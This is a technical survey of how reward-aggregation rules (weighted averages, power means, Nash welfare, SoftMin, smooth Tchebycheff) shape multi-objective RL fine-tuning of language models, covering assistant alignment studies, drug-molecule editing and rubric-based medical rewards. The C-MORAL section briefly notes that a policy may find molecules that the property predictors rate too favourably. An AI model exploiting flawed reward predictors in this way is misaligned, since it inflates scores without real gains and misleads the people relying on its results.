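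They also claim that the worst-off group is always the one whose own ideal policy, under the drift penalty, has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads its probability most evenly over the possible responses. This can't be true in general. Let one group's rewards for two responses be 1 and 0, and another's −1 and −3. The second group has the lower reward whatever the model does, but its preference is stronger, so its ideal policy has lower entropy. The claim doesn't account for the arbitrary zero point of each group's rewards, yet the paper's estimate of how much extra data the minimum rule needs depends on the claim. If each group's reward is set to zero at the starting model, a weaker version is plausible. A group with weak or inconsistent preferences can't gain much from any policy, so it tends to stay lowest and to limit the other groups' gains.

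### Reaching a non-linear rule through weighted averages

MaxMin-RLHF and direct training on a power mean both need a new training run whenever the designer changes the rule. Weighted averages don't. Under the drift penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If $r$ is a weighted average of several rewards, the exponential splits into factors, so

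$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the best policy for reward $i$ alone and the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. A designer can train each $\pi_i$ once and then combine their probabilities for any weights. The factorisation fails for non-linear rules.

Xiong and Singh get around this by searching for the right weights. They define a target set of reward lists whose power mean, for a chosen order $p \le 1$, is at least a threshold $c$. Their algorithm measures the current policy's average rewards and finds the point in the target set nearest to them. The direction from the averages to that point gives the weights for the next combined policy. The algorithm repeats this many times and averages the results.

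For example, suppose the current rewards are (0.9, 0.2) and the target is 0.5. For the minimum rule, the nearest point in the target set is (0.9, 0.5), so all the weight goes to the second reward. For the geometric mean, the nearest point is about (0.92, 0.27), which gives weights of 0.23 and 0.77.

With high probability, the distance between the final rewards and the target set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, provided the data cover each reward well, and the second shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. For the minimum rule with $m$ rewards, an error in choosing $c$ lowers the resulting minimum by at most $(\sqrt{m} + 1)$ times the size of the error.

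The choice of $c$ matters as much as the choice of $p$. If $c$ is too low, many policies meet the target and the method ranks them equally. If it is too high, the minimum rule starts to behave like an average. With $c = 0.5$, the outcome (0.5, 0.5) meets the target and (0.9, 0.3) misses it by 0.2. With $c = 2$, (0.5, 0.5) misses by 2.12 and (0.9, 0.3) by 2.02, so the lopsided outcome is closer.

The method gives each group its own weights, order $p$ and target. It then trains a policy either to satisfy every group or to keep the combined distance from their targets small. But all groups share the same underlying rewards, so they can disagree about how much harmlessness matters compared with helpfulness, but not about what is harmful. Many real disagreements are about what is harmful.

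The experiments combined policies based on Llama 2 7B that Xiong and Singh had trained separately for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, so the rewards measured qualities of a response, not the preferences of groups. They used $p = 0.5$ and only seven rounds of a simplified version of the method, which averages the weights instead of the rewards. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this version. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the result was 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.103 for combining the policies with fixed weights and 1.314 for training directly on the non-linear reward. For harmlessness and humour, it performed about the same as fixed weights in three of five settings.

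The poor result for direct training is weak evidence about non-linear rules in general. The power mean isn't defined for negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced them with zero in that baseline, and they suspect that training stalled because a reward clipped at zero has no slope. The projection method needs almost no training for a new rule, but the combined model has to compute the probabilities of every separate policy for each token it generates.

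## Comparing aggregation rules in language-model assistants

Researchers can isolate the effect of an aggregation rule by training the same assistant several times on the same reward dimensions and changing only the rule. The comparisons published since 2024 have reached different conclusions about how much the rule matters, and its effect is often hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

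### Seven rules for twelve principles

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, replaced an assistant's single reward model with twelve, one for each principle, such as factuality, toxicity, conciseness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on each principle, and Williams trained a separate preference model on each set of comparisons. An aggregation rule then combined the twelve scores into one reward, which PPO maximised.

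The seven rules were a weighted sum with weights fitted to human preferences, the minimum, a softened minimum, the average minus a penalty for variance, the score a third of the way up from the lowest, the median and the geometric mean. The softened minimum is not SoftMin. It is a weighted average of the rewards,

$$f(r) = \sum_i w_i r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}},$$

where a low temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward. Raising reward $j$ changes this score at a rate of $w_j\big(1 - (r_j - f)/T\big)$, which is negative once $r_j$ exceeds the aggregate by more than $T$. With $T = 0.2$, improving (0.5, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.1) lowers the score from 0.148 to 0.114, whereas SoftMin with $k = 5$ rises from 0.213 to 0.235. Williams requires a rule to be monotonic in every reward, but this one isn't, and neither is the variance penalty.

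The first test, which involved no training of the assistant, measured how often a combined score favoured the response that people had preferred in a public dataset. All six rules in this test did better than a single preference model, and none was clearly better than the others. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, with each rule, and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the results. Every version beat one trained on a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise".

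This is only weak evidence that the rule never matters, because some of the principles correlated fairly strongly. If one response is better than another on every principle, the average, the product and the minimum all rank it higher, so their rankings can differ only for responses that do well on one principle and badly on another. The geometric mean also needs positive scores with a meaningful zero, and scores from preference models don't have a meaningful zero.

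### Multiplying probabilities

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to fix the zero in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). The designer picks a reference score $c_i$ for each reward model, for example the score of a reasonably good response from the starting model. Because reward models learn from comparisons, $p_i = \sigma(r_i - c_i)$ is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new response to one with the reference score. Training then maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

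$$\sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - c_i) = \log \prod_i p_i.$$

If the judgements on different dimensions are independent, the product of the $p_i$ is the probability that the response beats the reference on every dimension. The sum of log-sigmoid rewards is the logarithm of this product, so maximizing it maximizes Nash welfare with probabilities in place of rewards. This works for negative scores too, because every $p_i$ is positive.

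Suppose one response scores 3 above the reference on the first dimension and 2 below it on the second, while another equals the reference on both. The first response has the higher sum, 1 to 0. But the second has the higher product of probabilities, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with about 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.11 for the first.

The marginal weight on reward $i$ is $1 - p_i$. For the lopsided response, the weight is 0.05 on the high score and 0.88 on the low one. It never exceeds 1, so a very low score can't dominate the update as it can under the log-product of raw rewards.

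The reference score controls how much compensation the rule allows. When all the scores are far below their references, $\log \sigma(x)$ is close to $x$, so the rule behaves like a plain sum. A designer who sets the references too high will therefore get almost the same ranking as from adding the scores. The rule also loses scale invariance, because doubling a reward model's scores changes the probabilities.

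Wang and colleagues trained models to be helpful and harmless, and reported better results with transformed rewards than with untransformed ones. But the transformation changes training even when there is only one reward, because it weakens the incentive to raise a score that is already high. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this effect rather than from multiplying the rewards.

### Rewards that act as gates

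Some product rewards contain a factor that can only be 1 or 0. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) multiplies an accuracy score by a format check of this kind when training a language model to grade mathematical proofs, so a response in the wrong format earns nothing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward added format and accuracy instead, so a correct answer in the wrong format still earned half the maximum reward.

A pass-or-fail factor makes the reward equal to the other score if a response passes and 0 if it fails. A higher score therefore cannot make up for a failed check, whereas Nash welfare lets one graded reward compensate for another.

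For a gate $g$ that is 0 or 1 and a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the product and the minimum are the same number:

$$g \cdot s = \min(g, s).$$

So a successful training run with a gate supports the minimum rule as much as it supports Nash welfare.

The gate does allow a trade-off between responses. The policy's average reward is its pass rate multiplied by the average score of the responses that pass. A policy that passes 90% of the time with an average score of 0.5 does as well as one that passes 50% of the time with an average score of 0.9. Training can therefore increase the average reward even as format failures rise, if better scores on the passing responses more than offset the failures.

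### GTAlign's product of two welfare scores

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a product of graded scores in *GTALIGN*. Their method, GTAlign, gives each response a user-welfare score $U$ and a model-welfare score $L$. Before answering, the model must also write a small payoff table estimating how much the user and the model would each gain from a direct answer, a clarifying question or both.

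| Component | Weight in user welfare | Weight in model welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Response length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning | 0.3 | – |
| Required format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

The preferred length is 100 to 1,000 tokens for user welfare and 500 to 1,500 for model welfare. Despite its name, model welfare is a list of things the designers want from a response. The reward is

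$$W = \sqrt{UL}.$$

Zhu and colleagues used three conditions to choose this rule from the weighted power means. Swapping $U$ and $L$ must leave $W$ unchanged, raising either score must raise $W$, and $W$ must be 0 whenever either score is 0. The last condition excludes every order above 0, and they picked order 0, the geometric mean. Its square root makes $W$ double when both scores double. The harmonic mean, of order −1, also meets the three conditions when both scores are positive, so the conditions alone don't determine the choice.

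The product limits how far a high $U$ can make up for a low $L$, and vice versa, but the components within each are still combined by a weighted average, so a high component can offset a low one. A wrong answer that is perfect in every other respect gets $U = 0.5$ and $L = 0.6$, so $W \approx 0.55$. A fully correct answer that fails on everything else gets $U = 0.5$ and $L = 0.4$, so $W \approx 0.45$. The arithmetic mean of $U$ and $L$ gives almost the same numbers, 0.55 and 0.45.

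The experiments used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the answers. The table gives the average $W$, called social welfare, for each training reward.

| Training reward | Mathematics | Writing | Ambiguous questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
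| User welfare only | 0.438 | 0.558 | 0.606 | 0.550 |
| Model welfare only | 0.413 | 0.464 | 0.698 | 0.632 |
| Average of the two | 0.426 | 0.554 | 0.701 | 0.682 |
| Root of the product | 0.500 | 0.590 | 0.731 | 0.714 |

The product's reported average gain of 7.2% is measured against the best of the other three rewards on each task. The gain is 14.2% on mathematics and between 4.3% and 5.7% on the other tasks.

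The product-trained model was trained to maximise social welfare, so it should score highest on that measure. More surprisingly, it also had a higher average of $U$ and $L$ than the model trained on that average, by 0.514 to 0.459 on mathematics and by smaller margins on the other three tasks. On mathematics, it also had higher user welfare than the model trained on user welfare alone. The alternatives were therefore probably less well trained, either by chance or because the product is easier to learn from.

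The study doesn't report repeated runs for this comparison, but its sensitivity tests suggest how much results vary. Two pairs of entries in those tests have identical weights for user welfare. The entries differ by 2.1 percentage points in one pair and 2.9 in the other on a measure of how often responses reach the best trade-offs found. On mathematics, the product-trained model beat the average-trained one by 2.9 points on the same type of measure.

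The marginal weights suggest why the product could have helped on mathematics. At the average-trained model's user welfare of $U = 0.292$ and model welfare of $L = 0.626$, the product gives user welfare $0.626/0.292 \approx 2.1$ times the weight of model welfare, and only user welfare includes short reasoning. The product-trained model's outputs were indeed much shorter, at 1,638 tokens against 4,053. An average with about twice as much weight on user welfare would also shift training toward user welfare, but Zhu and colleagues tested only equal weights.

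### Measures other than the training reward

Answer quality is part of both welfare scores, so it isn't independent of the reward, but measuring it doesn't depend on how the rule combines the scores. The most reliable measure is accuracy on mathematics, because the judge compares the final answer with a known solution. The model trained on the product of the scores got 49.8% right, compared with 45.5% for the model trained on user welfare alone and 41.9% for the model trained on the average.

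The safety results are harder to interpret. The product-trained model scored 0.980 for answer quality and the average-trained model 0.609, but when the judge instead checked whether each model had behaved appropriately, the figures were 97.3% and 94.3%. The descriptions of the quality score also conflict. The reward description assigns 1 to redirecting a harmful request to a safe topic and 0.5 to a plain refusal, while the judge's instructions assign 0.5 to a safe alternative and 1 to a plain refusal. The three-point gap in appropriate behaviour is therefore the more cautious estimate.

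Training on the product of the rewards (Nash welfare) improved answer quality by an average of 7.4% over the best alternative on three datasets that weren't used in training. Nearly all of this gain came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, where the score rose from 0.404 to 0.496. The product scored only half a percentage point higher on the new mathematics problems, and training on user welfare alone did better on ambiguous conversations.

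The two models can also be compared without using the product as the measure, by counting the prompts on which one Pareto-dominates the other on the two welfare scores. On mathematics, the product-trained model dominated on 106 prompts, the average-trained model on 35, and neither on 196. The product-trained model also dominated more often on the other three tasks. These counts are better evidence than the 7.2%, although a second measure, the area covered by the best trade-offs, slightly favoured the average-trained model on writing and safety.

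Human ratings would be the most independent test of the aggregation rules, but the three annotators didn't rate the models trained with the other rewards. They gave GTAlign an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate example responses. This shows that GTAlign's training improved the assistant, but not that multiplying the rewards caused the improvement.

GTAlign also uses two rules. The training prompt instructs the model to choose the action with the highest sum of payoffs in its table, while the reward uses a product. The prompt allows negative payoffs, for which a product would make little sense.

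### Smooth Tchebycheff, a relative of SoftMin

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine methods for combining rewards or their gradients, including one closely related to SoftMin. That method, smooth Tchebycheff, is a version of the Chebyshev rule that takes all the weighted shortfalls from a target into account but gives the largest the most weight. For weights $w_i$, targets $z_i$ and sharpness $k$, it maximises

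$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_i e^{k w_i(z_i - r_i)}.$$

If every weight is 1 and every target is $z$, this equals $S_k(r) - z - (\ln n)/k$, so it ranks outcomes exactly as SoftMin does.

The study covered six datasets and nine models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion. The comparisons of all nine methods used the smaller models on MATH-500 (competition math problems) and IFEval (instruction following).

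On MATH-500, each response passed or failed three checks, for correctness, clear layout and brevity. When the checks have equal weights and targets, SoftMin's score for a single response depends only on how many of them it passes.

| Checks passed | Average | SoftMin, k = 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When each check is pass or fail, SoftMin and the average rank responses identically, but most of the SoftMin score comes from passing the last remaining check. Two responses that pass the same number of checks get the same SoftMin score, even if one has a correct answer and the other only a clear layout.

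With the equally weighted average, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base quickly learned to solve about half of the test problems, but accuracy then fell to about 36% as its responses shrank to little more than 100 tokens. Training on accuracy alone ended at 53.5%, so most of the loss came from the other two rewards. Of the ten methods for combining rewards, smooth Tchebycheff and a method that treats some rewards as constraints finished with the highest accuracy, about 44%. COVER, the paper's own method, followed with 42%. The test set has 100 problems and each method was run once, so this order could easily change. The two leaders' responses were three to four times as long as COVER's.

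In Lu and Jiang's experiments on MATH-500, the starting model mattered more than the aggregation rule. They define interference as one reward falling well below its peak while another improves. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods, including smooth Tchebycheff, improved all three rewards. Of the remaining two, the plain average showed interference and the other failed to learn.

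### A collapse under a smooth minimum

On IFEval, the rewards were helpfulness, conciseness and the fraction of instructions followed. The helpfulness reward is a crude stand-in that counts words, up to 150. The table gives the final averages for Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT, an instruction-tuned model.

| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |
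| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.241 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.674 | 0.628 | 0.961 |
| COVER | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.890 |

Smooth Tchebycheff is meant to protect the lowest reward, but it drove helpfulness to zero by teaching the model to write one-token responses. This result is poor even by SoftMin's own standard, so the fault isn't in how SoftMin ranks the models' average rewards. With equal weights and targets, SoftMin always lies between the lowest reward and the plain average. It is therefore at most 0.414 for the collapsed model and at least 0.693 for the model trained on the plain average, whatever the sharpness.

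The mixture of graded and pass-or-fail rewards may explain why the model trained with SoftMin ends up writing one-token responses. A response that fails the conciseness check scores 0 on it, while its other rewards might be 0.5 and 0.75. SoftMin with $k = 5$ would then put about 90% of its weight on conciseness. A response passes the check if it is shorter than the average training response so far, so the standard gets stricter as the model writes less. Once all responses are one token long, responses to the same prompt earn almost the same rewards, and the model has little left to learn from, even though helpfulness now has the most weight.

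Nash-MTL treats each update as a bargaining problem between the rewards and looks for the direction that maximizes the product of their immediate improvements. This differs from Nash welfare in the sense of multiplying the rewards themselves, because a reward that is already very low gets no extra weight for being low. Nash-MTL's place in the table is uncertain because its helpfulness score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

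### When an update lowers one of the rewards

Lu and Jiang also derive a formula that applies to any rule that scores single responses. If $s$ is the aggregate score and $\eta$ is a small step size, an idealised update changes the average of reward $m$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. A reward rises if the responses with high aggregates also tend to have high values of that reward.

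Suppose a model gives two responses equally often, with rewards (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Their averages are 0.55 and 0.50, so training on the average favours the first response and lowers the second reward. Their products are 0.18 and 0.25, so training on the product favours the second response and lowers the first reward. Under either rule, the model would have to find a better response to raise both rewards, because shifting between these two raises one and lowers the other.

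The formula doesn't explain why accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak, because the covariance between accuracy and the aggregate was almost never negative there. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the formula covering only a single small step. The formula may also fail because it treats each prompt's probabilities as if they could change separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

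COVER uses the formula to adjust a weighted average. It raises the weight on a reward whenever a version of this covariance falls below a target, and never lowers it. In separate runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the highest target raised accuracy's share of the total weight from 33% to 74%. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, about the level smooth Tchebycheff had reached, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. In this case, then, a weighted average can match the smooth minimum on the hard reward if its weights favour that reward strongly enough.

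## Optimising drug molecules under competing requirements

A drug for the brain has to reach the brain without damaging the heart or liver, and doing very well on one requirement doesn't make up for failing another. There is therefore a stronger reason to combine rewards with a product or a minimum here than in most assistant tasks. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to edit molecules, and compares the arithmetic mean of the rewards with the geometric mean and a form of SoftMin.

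### Editing a molecule

The benchmark and the starting models come from *Large Language Models for Controllable Multi-property Multi-objective Molecule Optimization* (Dey, Hu and Ning, 2025). The model reads a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text that represents its chemical structure, and returns an edited version. The benchmark covers ten properties, including the ability to cross from the blood into the brain (BBBP), general drug-likeness (QED), and PlogP, which combines solubility with how easy the molecule is to make. Others are risks to keep low, such as blocking hERG, a potassium channel that the heart depends on.

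Each property has a target level $\Theta$ and a margin $\Delta$. If the original molecule falls short of a property's target, the edit must improve that property by at least $\Delta$. If the original already meets the target, the property may change by at most $\Delta$ in either direction. An edit succeeds only if every property passes its test. A stricter measure requires every property to reach its target. Dey and colleagues set the targets at the 60th percentile of their training molecules, so a molecule that reaches them is better than typical but not necessarily safe.

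The edit should also keep most of the original structure. Tanimoto similarity measures this by dividing the number of small structural features the two molecules share by the number that appear in either. *C-MORAL* targets a similarity of 0.6.

### Sigmoid scores

The properties have different ranges, and for some of them lower is better. *C-MORAL* uses the logistic function, also called a sigmoid, to turn each one into a score between 0 and 1. A simple version for a property $p$ where higher is better is

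$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p - \Theta)/\Delta}}.$$

A property exactly at its target scores 0.5, one margin above it scores 0.73, and three margins above it scores 0.95. Improving the property beyond that adds almost nothing to the score.

Suppose a molecule has a BBBP of 0.85, a PlogP of 0.2 and a QED of 0.70. The benchmark's targets are 0.8, 1.5 and 0.9, with margins of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.1, so the model has to raise PlogP and QED while keeping BBBP about the same. GRPO and GDPO need a group of edits to compare, and *C-MORAL* uses groups of four.

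| Edit | BBBP | PlogP | QED | Sigmoid scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.62, 0.50, 0.38 |
| B | 0.85 | 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.95, 0.05 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.62, 0.27, 0.27 |
| D | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.70 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.12 |

Only A succeeds. B raises PlogP far beyond the target and makes QED worse.

### One molecule through both pipelines

With GRPO, *C-MORAL* takes the geometric mean of each edit's scores and then standardises the results within the group. Edit B gets $(0.62 \times 0.95 \times 0.05)^{1/3} \approx 0.30$. The group's mean is 0.36 and its standard deviation is 0.08, so B's advantage is −0.69.

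GDPO standardises each property within the group before anything is combined. B's scores become +0.58, +1.33 and −1.21. A geometric mean of negative numbers makes no sense, so *C-MORAL* uses a log-sum-exp here:

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln \sum_i e^{-k a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the standardised score on property $i$. This is SoftMin without the factor $1/n$. For edits with the same number of properties, leaving out the factor shifts every result by the same constant, and GDPO's final step over the batch removes that constant. With the factor restored and $k = 5$, B gets −0.99.

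The table shows the final advantages under both pipelines, and under the arithmetic mean for comparison. For simplicity, these four edits are the whole batch.

| Edit | GRPO, arithmetic mean | GRPO, geometric mean | GDPO, arithmetic mean | GDPO, SoftMin, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.69 | +1.64 | +1.17 | +1.58 |
| B | +1.26 | −0.69 | +0.55 | −0.06 |
| C | −0.88 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| D | −1.07 | −0.91 | −1.51 | −1.17 |

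GRPO with the arithmetic mean reinforces B more than it reinforces the only edit that succeeds. The geometric mean and SoftMin both discourage B, although SoftMin barely does.

The batch step matters more with SoftMin than with the average. Standardised scores average zero over a group, and SoftMin is never higher than the average of its inputs, so its results are negative overall. In the example, even A gets −0.22 before the batch step, and without that step training would make all four edits less likely. This may be part of why *C-MORAL* found the step important for stable training.

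### Results of the ablation

The ablation starts from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on pairs of similar molecules using Dey and colleagues' method. The figures are averages over five in-domain tasks, each a combination of properties that the starting model had seen in training.

| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
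| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean, sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, log-sum-exp | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, log-sum-exp, sigmoid scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

Training with the arithmetic mean left the model worse than it was before training. Its molecules also lost most of their resemblance to the originals. If two molecules have 50 structural features each, a similarity of 0.58 means they share about 37 of them, while 0.28 means they share about 22. The success test ignores similarity, so this is a separate failure. The models trained with the mean changed the molecules much more and still met the requirements less often.

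Similarity only roughly indicates whether a molecule's core was kept, because it counts features anywhere in the molecule. The GRPO and GDPO models have the same average similarity, but in the one case that *C-MORAL* illustrates, the GRPO model replaced much of the core while the GDPO model kept it and changed the outer parts.

### How much of the gain comes from the rule

Under GRPO, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean added 15.5 percentage points, and using sigmoid scores added another 9.2. Under GDPO, the same two changes added 27.8 and 9.7 points. In these results, the choice of mean made more difference than the use of sigmoid scores.

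The geometric mean alone beat the starting model by only 6.0 points and the log-sum-exp alone by only 3.6, so changing the rule mostly recovered performance that averaging had lost. The sigmoid scores accounted for about 60% of the final improvement under GRPO and 73% under GDPO.

Neither split is reliable, because the ablation adds sigmoid scores only to the non-linear rules and never tests them with the arithmetic mean. A sigmoid score levels off once a property is well past its target, which might prevent much of the collapse without any change of rule. In the worked example, sigmoid scores aren't enough under GRPO, where their average still ranks B first. But with raw property values B's lead would be far larger, since its PlogP alone exceeds the sum of A's three values.

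*C-MORAL* attributes the benefit of sigmoid scores to reduced scale mismatch, so that properties with wide ranges no longer dominate, but the sigmoid's shape is a more plausible explanation. Scale mismatch can't be the whole explanation, and differences in units can't be any part of it, because multiplying one property's score by ten leaves the geometric mean's ranking unchanged, and GDPO standardises every property before combining them. The sigmoid's shape gives the geometric mean a sensible zero and stops one extreme value from hiding the other differences in a group. If edit B had a PlogP of 10, for instance, the gap between A and C on that property after standardising would be only 0.27 with raw values, compared with 0.85 with sigmoid scores.

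The ablation also doesn't show whether the product or SoftMin is better, because it tests each with a different algorithm. The final results are close, and GRPO's small lead comes entirely from one task, which combines activity at a dopamine receptor (DRD2), intestinal absorption, low mutagenicity and drug-likeness. On that task, GRPO succeeds on 38.2% of molecules and GDPO on 25.6%. On the other four tasks, GDPO is slightly ahead, 52.4% to 51.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GDPO leads on the DRD2 task, 24.4% to 16.6%.

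A swing like that could easily come from variation between training runs. *C-MORAL* gives one figure per configuration and no spread over repeated runs. With 500 test molecules per task, sampling error on a five-task average is only about one point, but this doesn't include the randomness of training. The collapse under averaging is too large to dismiss, especially as it appeared with both algorithms, while differences of two or three points between the better methods mean little.

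### Does the shape of the trade-off explain the collapse?

*C-MORAL* describes the Pareto front between competing properties as typically "strictly concave" and claims that a linear objective on such a front inevitably ends at an extreme.

The claim is false if "concave" has its usual meaning of a curve that bulges away from the origin. On the quarter circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, for example, the sum $x + y$ is highest at the midpoint, (0.71, 0.71). Weighted averages work here because the attainable set under such a front is convex.

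The claim is correct if the front bends in towards the origin instead, as with the outcomes (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) earlier. Choosing between the two ends at random still gives better average rewards, but a chemist needs one molecule that passes every test.

When the front bends inwards, the geometric mean isn't always highest at a balanced point. If the front runs from (1, 0.3) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 1), the products are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.30, so the geometric mean is highest at the ends. The minimum and SoftMin with $k = 5$ are both highest at the middle point. The geometric mean is highest in the middle only if the front bends inwards less sharply than the curves of equal product.

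*C-MORAL* asserts that real fronts have the required non-convex shape but doesn't measure one, and its results can be explained without it. Even on a front that bulges outwards, averaging can neglect a hard property if another is much easier to raise. The earlier rewards of $3\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{1-x}$ form such a front. Maximising their average leaves the hard one at only 0.32, while maximising their product raises it to 0.71, so only the product would meet a requirement of at least 0.5 on that property. An easy property seems at least as likely to have caused the collapse as a non-convex attainable set.

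### Combinations the starting model hadn't seen

The five out-of-domain tasks combine the same properties in ways the starting model was not trained on. With the full method, Mistral's success rate rose from 24.4% to 39.5% under GRPO and 38.3% under GDPO, while Llama's rose from 25.2% to 37.2% and 35.6%, respectively. Similarity barely changed for Mistral, staying between 0.59 and 0.60, and rose for Llama from 0.57 to 0.60 under GRPO and 0.59 under GDPO.

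The models in *C-MORAL* may have had reinforcement learning on the same out-of-domain combinations they were later tested on. The paper lists 10,000 training molecules per task, and its training curves come from one of those combinations. If so, "out-of-domain" describes only the earlier supervised stage, and the tests don't measure transfer in the ordinary sense.

The gains are also uneven. For Mistral with GRPO, three tasks improved by between 17 and 27 points, while the other two rose from 4.8% to 7.6% and from 1.4% to 3.4%. These two are the only tasks in the benchmark that require a molecule to act on the DRD2 receptor without acting on hERG, a conflict that Dey and colleagues describe as typical of antipsychotic drugs. Non-linear aggregation can favour an edit that satisfies both requirements only after the model has generated one.

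### The best of twenty candidates

At test time, the model generates 20 candidates for each molecule with beam search, which keeps the most probable strings. *C-MORAL* then checks the candidates with the property predictors and picks the one with the largest average relative improvement among those that pass, or among all 20 if none pass.

A success rate of 48.9% means that 48.9% of molecules had at least one acceptable edit among their 20 candidates. The share of individual candidates that succeed could be anywhere from about 3%, if successes were spread evenly and independently, to 49%, if all the candidates for a molecule passed or failed together. Since one success is enough, more varied candidates can raise the rate, so one aggregation rule could beat another by keeping the model's outputs more diverse. The measure is reasonable for a chemist who can run the same filter, but it is less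 informative about how the policy performs on a typical attempt, which is what the aggregation rule acts on in training.

The figures for relative improvement deserve less weight because they divide each change by the property's original value, which can be close to zero for DRD2 activity. GDPO's average in-domain improvement of 110.4 (11,040%) comes almost entirely from the two tasks that include DRD2, where the improvements are 391.5 and 151.5. Those for the other three tasks are between 0.5 and 4.2.

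Success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. Dey and colleagues count any improvement in a deficient property as success, and report about 71% in-domain and 63% out-of-domain for what appears to be the same starting Mistral model. *C-MORAL* reports 33.7% and 24.4%, and its requirement of a minimum improvement probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Predicted and measured properties

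No one made or tested these molecules. Software predicts their properties, and both papers acknowledge that the predictions can be wrong. The chance of at least one error grows when a molecule has to meet several requirements at once. If five independent predictions were each right 90% of the time, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

Optimisation makes prediction errors a bigger problem, because *C-MORAL* uses predicted properties for the training reward, for choosing among the 20 candidates and for the final score. If the policy finds molecules that a predictor rates too favourably, the error raises their scores at all three stages. A stricter aggregation rule, such as taking the minimum, does not prevent this, because it treats an inflated safety score the same as an accurate one.

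The predictors' errors matter less for the comparison between rules, because the models trained on the arithmetic mean could exploit the same predictors and still scored badly on them. The ablation is therefore decent evidence that plain averaging was a bad way to train on these rewards, but much weaker evidence that 48.9% of the molecules have a better version that would work in a laboratory.

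## SoftMin over many rubric scores

The drug experiments combined a few properties, each with a fixed target. A medical question may need a longer checklist, which changes from question to question. RVPO, a method from Montero and colleagues at Apple, applies SoftMin to as many as 17 yes-or-no scores for one response. The first version of the paper, published in May 2026, used one run per configuration in the medical experiments. The October 2026 revision replaces those results with averages over five random seeds.

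### From checklist to update

The checklists, called rubrics, come from earlier work by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *Rubrics as Rewards*, they had GPT-4o write one for each of 20,000 medical prompts, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion is labeled as one of four types: essential, important, optional or pitfall (an error to avoid). They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, a language model judges each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. In the other, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did better overall.

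RVPO keeps the criteria separate. Training on one batch of prompts works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and gpt-4o-mini judges every response on each of the prompt's 5 to 17 criteria.
2. The algorithm standardises each criterion's scores within the group of 16, exactly as GDPO does.
3. It combines each response's standardised scores with SoftMin, where GDPO would average them.
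4. It standardises the results over the whole batch and updates the policy, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The third step applies the usual SoftMin formula to a response's standardised scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ on the prompt's $M$ criteria, instead of to raw rewards. The factor $1/M$ matters because prompts have different numbers of criteria. Without it, at $k = 2$, a response to a prompt with 17 criteria would score about 0.6 lower than a response to one with 5, even if every standardised score were the same.

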